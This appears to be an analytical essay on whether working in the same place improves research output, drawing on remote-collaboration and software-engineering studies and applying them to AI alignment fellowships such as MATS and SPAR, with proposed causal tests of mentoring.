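Better technology may have removed the disadvantage of distance for some teams. In *Disrupting Science*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) studied teams that began in one place and later moved apart. They used difference-in-differences to compare how disruptive the teams' papers were before and after the move. On average, moving apart led to fewer breakthroughs. But a VoxEU column on the research, also titled *Disrupting science*, reports that the effect reversed after 2010, probably because remote collaboration tools had improved.

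This conflicts with the study by Lin and colleagues, who report a penalty in every period, although Frey worked on both studies. The difference may come from the teams they compared. Members of a team that splits up already know each other, while many other remote teams have never worked in the same place. Video calls may be enough to continue a partnership but not to build one. Teams that expect to work badly at a distance may also stop publishing together, which would make the remaining split teams look better.

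Research since the pandemic does not clearly support a reversal. *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (2025) reports that cross-border partnerships increased after 2020 while the citation impact of research declined. Remote work may have lowered quality, but the pandemic also changed what scientists studied and how much time they had.

Zhang and Yang (2024), in *Networks and Productivity*, examined 1,671 economists at leading American departments. Coauthors' output had a statistically significant effect on an economist's own output before the pandemic but not during it. The average economist's publications rose from 3.1 in 2019 to 3.6 in 2020, even though fewer pairs of economists published together. But many of the 2020 papers must have been under way before universities closed, and the coauthor effect may have persisted even though it was no longer statistically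 significant. The study also covers coauthors wherever they worked, so it does not test the value of being in the same building.

### Software engineers a ten-minute walk apart

The most detailed evidence on training comes from a study by Emanuel and colleagues of software engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024. On average, the engineers were 29 years old and had been at the firm for only 16 months. Before they could add code to the firm's systems, at least one other engineer had to review it and comment online, so the researchers could count the feedback each engineer received. Their data on the main code base cover 1,055 engineers and 174,014 comments.

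Before the pandemic, some teams sat in one building and others were split between two buildings ten minutes apart on the same campus. Whether a team was split depended partly on chance, such as whether a new member could find a free desk near the others. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked from home and the teams no longer differed in proximity, which allows a difference-in-differences comparison.

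| Extra comments per program on one-building teams | Number | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Offices open | 1.92 | 24% |
| Offices closed | 0.57 | 7% |
| Change, adjusted for differences between engineers | −1.47 | −18% |

The loss came entirely from teammates' comments. Comments from engineers on other teams, about half of the total, changed similarly for both groups. If the loss had occurred because the one-building teams were working on code that needed more review before the pandemic, they should also have lost more comments from other teams.

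The loss was larger than average for engineers who were new to the firm, young or female. When the offices closed, new engineers on one-building teams lost 2.0 more comments per program than new engineers on split teams, and the difference was 2.5 for engineers under 29. Older engineers who had been at the firm longer showed no effect. Women lost 3.7 comments and men lost 1.0, partly because women asked fewer people for feedback when they worked remotely.

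The lost feedback was useful, too. Emanuel and colleagues asked outside engineers to rate a sample of 5,377 comments, then trained a model on those ratings to predict the rest. The number of comments that were probably helpful, or that explained their reasoning, fell by a slightly larger percentage than the total number of comments.

Engineers with teammates in the other building received no more feedback than those with teammates in other states. Even engineers who sat in the same building gave each other 14.5% less feedback if one teammate was elsewhere. One reason may be that teams moved their short daily meetings online to include that person, so the others lost a chance to talk face to face.

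### What experienced engineers gave up

Helping teammates takes time. Compared with engineers on split teams, experienced engineers who lost contact with their teammates wrote 0.58 more programs a month after the offices closed. Newer engineers wrote 0.30 more, probably because they had fewer comments to address. These are large changes, since the typical engineer wrote about two programs a month in the main code base.

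The firm later asked its staff to return to the office three days a week. Engineers whose whole team was on the main campus could meet in person again, while those with teammates at other sites mostly could not. This provided another test, with data on code quality as well as quantity.

| After the return, for teams on one site | Change relative to distributed teams |
|---|---|
| Programs that added files later deleted | −2.2 percentage points |
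| Same, engineers under 29 | −4.6 percentage points |
| Programs that introduced serious bugs | −1.4 percentage points |
| Programs written per month | −0.91 (−12%) |
| Same, engineers aged 29 or over | −1.4 |

When a team worked on one site, its younger engineers wrote better code but its older engineers wrote less, and in the short run the gain in quality does not make up for the drop in quantity. About 15% of programs added files that the firm later deleted, so about 85 of every 100 programs would be free of this problem. A team on one site would write 88 programs instead of 100, and if 13% had the problem, about 77 would remain. By this rough measure, useful output falls by about 9%.

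The benefit to the firm depends on what engineers learn and how long they stay. During the closures, those who had previously sat with their teammates introduced fewer bugs than those who had not. This suggests that they had learned something lasting, although the firm did not record code quality before the closures, so some of them may have been better engineers from the start. By the end of the closures, almost a quarter of the engineers who had sat with their teammates had left for better jobs, compared with a sixth of the others.

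Some of the value of training therefore went to other employers, which gives a firm less reason to pay for it. In a 2023 version of the study, Emanuel and colleagues reported that proximity slowed engineers' pay rises at first but increased them in the long run. In the 2025 version, they found no significant difference in total pay at the firm.

While the firm's offices were closed, engineers under 29 made up less than a third of its recruits, compared with over half before the closures and after the return. If other employers also hire fewer young people when their offices close, remote work could reduce both how many people get training and how much each receives.

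Giving feedback may reduce a professor's measured output less than a senior engineer's, because a professor who improves a student's experiment often becomes a coauthor of the resulting paper, while an engineer who reviews someone else's program gets no program of their own from it. The data on feedback also end in December 2020, before AI coding assistants were widely available, so they cannot show whether these tools now answer questions that a new engineer would once have asked a colleague.

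### Which tasks still need people nearby

The internet has replaced proximity most in carrying out work that collaborators have already planned. Engineers could send each other data over Bitnet, and scientists today contribute to experiments about as often in remote teams as in local ones. A university that needs a distant specialist for one technical task has little reason to relocate that person.

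The internet has given researchers a wider choice of partners, but it hasn't made meeting in person unnecessary. Agrawal and Goldfarb checked the backgrounds of researchers in 163 of the collaborations they studied and found that many had once worked at the same institution, usually as professor and student. Email may have helped them continue a relationship that began in person, which fits Catalini's results from the Jussieu moves. But some people did find new partners. *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* reports that inventors with university connections patented substantially more after Bitnet arrived, mainly in new teams.

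Remote work may still narrow the range of people someone talks to. Yang and colleagues (2022) found that Microsoft employees communicated more within their existing groups when they worked remotely.

The evidence on generating ideas is mixed. Video calls reduced creativity in an experiment, but the estimated disadvantage for remote scientific teams is small and depends partly on a disputed index. Teams whose members already know each other may no longer have this disadvantage. Meeting in person occasionally might be enough for them, though none of these studies compared regular visits with working in the same place permanently.

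The case for proximity is strongest for training, although the best evidence comes from software rather than science. But a junior researcher who comes in every day will gain little if the senior researchers stay at home. After the retailer's return to the office, engineers on one-site teams were still near only 27% of their teammates on an average working day, mainly because they went in on only about two working days in five.

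## Does putting senior and junior alignment researchers together raise output?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend. Many enter the field by spending a few months on a project with a senior researcher, often in an office with others doing similar work. Funders believe this makes juniors more productive, but nobody appears to have published a causal study of whether it does. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, audited 17 training programmes and found that none had published results for a comparison group, such as rejected applicants. ML4Good, which was not in the audit, later released its own impact assessment, also without a comparison group.

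### How juniors meet seniors

MATS is a research fellowship whose mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and from independent research groups. It planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in *Summer 2026*, up from 98 fellows and 57 mentors in *Summer 2025*. The 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks, and fellows worked in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on the mentor's preference. According to MATS, about 75% of fellows continue with funding for another 6 to 12 months.

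Participants in LASR Labs' 13-week programme all work at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office they share with researchers from several other organisations. These include Pivotal's fellows, who spend nine weeks there and meet an outside mentor one-on-one each week. Anthropic funds fellows for four months to work on projects that its researchers propose. The fellows can use a shared workspace in Berkeley or London, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*.

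Constellation is a research centre in Berkeley that hosts many organisations. Juniors in its *Astra Fellowship* spend five months there with weekly mentoring, and the building receives more than 300 visitors a week. FAR.Labs, another shared office in Berkeley, had about 30 members in 2023, according to *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, and over 40 according to a later job advertisement, *Co-working Space Manager*.

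The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is remote and part-time, and offered more than 130 three-month projects in spring 2026. Mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week and mentors 2 to 10. The mentors are not always very senior, since SPAR typically looks for mentors with the research experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow.

Most of these programmes turn away far more people than they accept. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, according to an unsigned, unreviewed MATS analysis (2026). Language models graded the applications, about 600 applicants reached the mentors, and about 120 received offers. In autumn 2025, SPAR accepted 13% of applicants who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to six to ten, according to its *Advice for applying*. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that many fellowships accept fewer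 than 3% of applicants and that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026.

### Why alumni success does not measure the effect of mentoring

The organisations report good outcomes. The figure for SPAR comes from Kairos, the organisation that runs it, and covers Kairos's other programmes as well.

| Programme | Place | Length | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Mostly Berkeley | 12 weeks, often extended | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in the field |
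| LASR Labs | London | 13 weeks | 90% of alumni went on to work in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic | Berkeley or London | 4 months | Over 65% published work, over 35% joined Anthropic |
| Constellation (Astra) | Berkeley | 5 months | Over 80% of the first cohort work full-time in AI safety |
| Kairos (SPAR and others) | SPAR is remote | SPAR lasts 3 months | About 80 people found full-time roles |

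These figures could be high even if the mentors had no effect, because the programmes choose people who are likely to succeed. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications*, information from the application forms predicted fairly well which fellows would later publish. Given one fellow who later published and one who did not, the predictions ranked the one who published higher 72% to 78% of the time. This range is probably too high, because the analysis built and tested the predictions on the same fellows. Still, it suggests that some of the differences between alumni existed before they met a mentor.

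The share of fellows who have published also depends on how long they have had to do so. In a cohort with about two years to publish, 26 of 42 fellows had done so, compared with 12 of 87 in a cohort with about six months. Anthropic earlier reported that over 80% of its fellows had produced papers. The newer figure of 65% may be lower because recent fellows have not finished, or because some fellows produced papers but have not published them.

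Asking alumni what would have happened without MATS helps only a little. In one MATS survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Thomas-Walters points out that only 46% of alumni replied, and that 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. People willing to take part unpaid might well have found another way into the field.

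Of the 123 alumni who answered a later MATS survey in 2025, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills should lead to more research, but a better résumé or reference may only help one junior get a job ahead of another.

Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have entered the field anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the post. Suppose 75 of 100 alumni work in alignment, and 60 of them would have done so without the programme. If equally good people would have filled 10 of the other 15 posts, the programme has added 5 researchers. It may also have helped others start sooner or find a more suitable post, but the 75% figure does not measure that.

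### Arguments for and against sharing an office

People who have worked at Constellation mostly describe learning from mentors and conversations. Aryan Bhatt, who now runs a team at Redwood Research, says his mentor there taught him a lot about doing good research. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research institute Epoch AI, says every lunch at Constellation leads to rich discussions. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra and later founded the AI Futures Project with him.

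Constellation chose these testimonials for its own website, so they are weak evidence about the average resident. The AI Futures Project is a more specific example because its founders can name the programme that brought them together. It also fits the evidence that meeting in person helps people start collaborations. Ryan Kidd of MATS makes a similar argument in a reply to Thomas-Walters, quoting the head of Apollo Research, who said his organisation would not exist without MATS. If a few new organisations account for most of the benefit, the average fellow's output may not matter much. But founders this capable might also have met elsewhere.

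The growth of SPAR, a remote programme, is the main practical argument against relying on offices. Kairos says SPAR has quintupled in size and expects to accept well over 500 mentees in one round. A remote programme doesn't have to provide housing, meals or visas, so the same money can pay for more mentoring. A junior can also work with the most suitable mentor in any city. SPAR's growth shows that people want to join remote programmes, but it doesn't show that they learn as much as they would in an office.

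Another objection is that the field may not need more juniors. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations lack seniors who can supervise even promising juniors. If the number of jobs can't grow quickly, better-trained juniors will partly displace one another, as the Soviet émigrés displaced some American mathematicians.

Sharing an office may also make people's research more alike, as happened when laboratories became neighbours at Jussieu. That could help a team with a settled plan. In alignment, where researchers disagree about which approaches will work, it might leave some approaches untried.

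### How the field differs from the historical cases

German mathematics students spent about three years on a dissertation in a department of mathematicians. Few universities have a comparable group in alignment, so many juniors learn research in a fellowship instead. A project at LASR Labs lasts about three months. This may be enough to learn a technique and finish a paper, but it leaves less time than a dissertation to learn which problems are worth working on, particularly when the mentor has proposed the project. Extensions like those at MATS give juniors more time.

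Finished ideas also spread more easily than they did in the 1930s. In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, a public online forum. Anyone can read such a post or a preprint on the day it appears, so juniors don't need to sit near a senior to learn about a result. They may still need to sit near one to get comments on a draft or hear why an experiment failed.

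Mentor time limits how much of this help each junior gets. Kidd says MATS mentors are unpaid volunteers and that strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows. 115 people applied to mentor in MATS's *Summer 2025* cohort and 57 mentored in it, so a lack of volunteers does not fully explain the shortage.

Computing power is another difficulty, because a junior who joins a well-funded mentor often gets more of it. Anthropic and Constellation give fellows who run experiments about $15,000 a month for computing, while MATS offers $24,000 for its whole winter 2027 programme. A researcher comparing alumni could therefore credit a mentor with results that came from a larger budget. This problem hardly arose for the mathematicians of the 1930s, who needed little equipment.

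Confidentiality can keep a junior from learning what a nearby senior knows. Anthropic's fellows mostly use openly available models and public interfaces, not the company's internal systems, so a fellow may get good advice on a public project but learn little about how researchers study unreleased models. After its interviews, MATS recommended giving juniors access to the code organisations actually use.

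AI agents may also change what seniors get in return for mentoring. In the past, a junior could help a mentor in return by writing code and running experiments. If an agent can do much of that work, a senior has less reason to take on a beginner. The people MATS interviewed thought automation was raising the standard that human researchers have to meet. But a junior with good agents can also test more ideas, which would make advice on which ideas to test more valuable. The historical data don't cover either possibility.

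### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an office has 10 seniors who each produce 3 units of research a year and 40 juniors who each produce 1, so the seniors produce 30 units in total and the juniors 40. If working with the seniors raises every junior's output by 8%, the same percentage by which life scientists' output fell after a star coauthor died, the juniors gain 40 × 0.08 = 3.2 units. If mentoring reduces the seniors' output by 10%, they lose 30 × 0.10 = 3 units, so the office gains only 0.2 units, or about 0.3%.

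Mentoring could plausibly reduce a senior researcher's output by 10%. A senior who works 40 hours a week and mentors for four of them gives up 10% of that time, and SPAR's mentors give between two and ten hours a week. Experienced software engineers also wrote fewer programs when they sat with their teams.

More generally, let *n* be the number of juniors per senior, *r* the ratio of a senior's output to a junior's, *g* the juniors' percentage gain and *c* the seniors' percentage loss. Total output rises if

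g > c × r / n

In the example, the juniors must gain more than 10% × 3/4 = 7.5%. MATS had 1.2 fellows per mentor in summer 2026, and at that ratio the juniors would have to gain more than 25% to offset the same 10% loss. But a mentor with only one or two fellows would probably lose less than 10%.

The table shows how much the result depends on which historical effect is used.

| Assumed effect | Juniors' gain | Seniors' loss | Net change |
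|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors gain 8% as coauthors | 3.2 units | 3 units | +0.2 units |
| Juniors gain nothing, and seniors don't mentor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Juniors gain nothing, but seniors do mentor | 0 | 3 units | −3 units |
| Juniors gain as the German students did | 5.2 more people reach a publication mark | 3 units a year | Depends on later output |

The middle rows use Waldinger's near-zero estimate for the German professors who stayed. The last row uses his estimate for students, in which the share who published their dissertation in a leading journal rose from 24% to 37%. Among 40 juniors, the same rise would mean 40 × 0.13 = 5.2 more people publishing at that level.

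The training effect is counted in people, so comparing it with the seniors' lost research requires an assumption about how much each extra person would add to later output. Three years of mentoring, roughly the length of a German dissertation, would reduce the seniors' output by 9 units. To make up for that, each of the 5.2 extra people would have to produce about 1.7 more units over the rest of their career. That is less than two years of a junior's normal output, so training could easily make up for the loss even if the office produced less research in the meantime.

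None of these figures transfers directly to alignment research. The 8% comes from established coauthors, so applying it to all 40 juniors assumes that each would form an equally useful partnership, and that gaining a partner raises output as much as losing one lowers it. The gain for juniors could also be larger, since early-career coauthors lost the most.

The zero effect comes from professors who no longer needed supervision. The student effect comes from comparing better departments with weaker ones over several years. An alignment fellowship is much shorter, and its rejected applicants might find another mentor or have none.

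Counting units also leaves out differences in value. One discovery that makes a dangerous system safer could matter more than a hundred ordinary papers. If seniors are much more likely to make such a discovery, losing even 10% of their time could greatly reduce the value of the research.

### Comparing applicants near the admission line

Thomas-Walters proposes a cutoff test, which compares applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed. The two groups should be similar at the start, so a large difference later would suggest that the programme had an effect. She would check whether each person was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and whether they had published. Researchers could find much of this in public records, but the programme would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use their scores.

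The test requires a cutoff score that changes who gets a place. At MATS in 2026, the main score for experimental projects helped decide which applicants the mentors would see, but mentors almost never picked those near the bottom of that group. Applicants just above the cutoff therefore had hardly more chance of a place than those just below it. The cutoff was also not strict. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value* describes how some applicants with lower scores went through by other routes.

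A comparison based on the mentors' rankings would work better. MATS put about 63 people on a waiting list in 2026, and researchers could compare those who never got a place with the lowest-ranked people who did. With 63 people in each group, and assuming half of the waitlisted people would later work in the field, the effect would have to be about 25 percentage points for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Pooling four such cohorts would lower this to about 12 points, which is close to the effect on German students' publications.

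However, some rejected applicants find a place in another programme or apply again. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes being rejected by one programme in the second round and receiving an offer from Astra. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers* reports that about 26% of the 2026 applicants said they had applied before. If many people in the comparison group find mentors elsewhere, the test will understate the effect of having a mentor.

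Another objection is that a programme may exist mainly for its best few participants, who are well above the admission cutoff. An ML4Good staff member argued that in a typical group of 15, the top three often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right. A cutoff test can show whether to add more places, but not how much the best fellows gain.

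### Drawing lots for places and desks

A lottery among good applicants would avoid some of these problems. Kidd objects that MATS's mentors choose their own fellows and might leave if they had to accept others. He also thinks that AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, may be only a few years away, so even one weaker cohort would be a significant loss. Outcomes such as new organisations usually take another 6 to 18 months to appear.

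Little would be lost if applicants near the cutoff were almost equally good. Information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort, which suggests that selection is imprecise. But mentors rated only the people who got in, and applications may be better at distinguishing them from the thousands who did not.

Randomly assigning desks would be easier than randomly assigning mentors, because mentors could keep the fellows they had chosen. Constellation or LISA could randomly seat some fellows beside senior researchers who work on related topics and others on a different floor. Researchers would measure how much feedback each fellow received, what the fellows published without those seniors, and how much the seniors produced. If the fellows' output rose only as much as the seniors' output fell, seating them together would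 not raise total output.

Programmes could test remote work in a similar way. MATS already has both remote and in-person fellows, but mentors' preferences influence who works where, so comparing the existing groups would mislead. A fair test would include only pairs in which both the mentor and the fellow were willing to work either way, then assign each pair at random to remote or in-person work. Everyone would need the same computing budget and hours of mentoring, or the test would also measure the effects of those differences. Kidd suggests asking a panel of experts to assess fellows' research at the end of the programme, which would produce results much sooner than tracking their careers. The experts should not know which fellows had worked in the office.

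### Following juniors when a mentor leaves

Mentors sometimes leave a project for reasons that have nothing to do with the junior, such as illness or a new job. Researchers could compare juniors who lost a mentor this way with juniors whose mentors had similar records and stayed, as Kikuchi and Nakajima did with physics students in Tokyo. Three mentors' projects dropped out before or during the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, so one cohort would provide too few cases. Several organisations would have to combine their records over some years.

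They would also need to record why each mentor left and what happened next. If a mentor left because a project was failing, the departure would look more harmful than it was. If a fellow follows the mentor to a new organisation, the relationship continues in a different office. Comparing these fellows with those who stay in the same office and get a new mentor could help separate the value of a particular senior from the value of the place.
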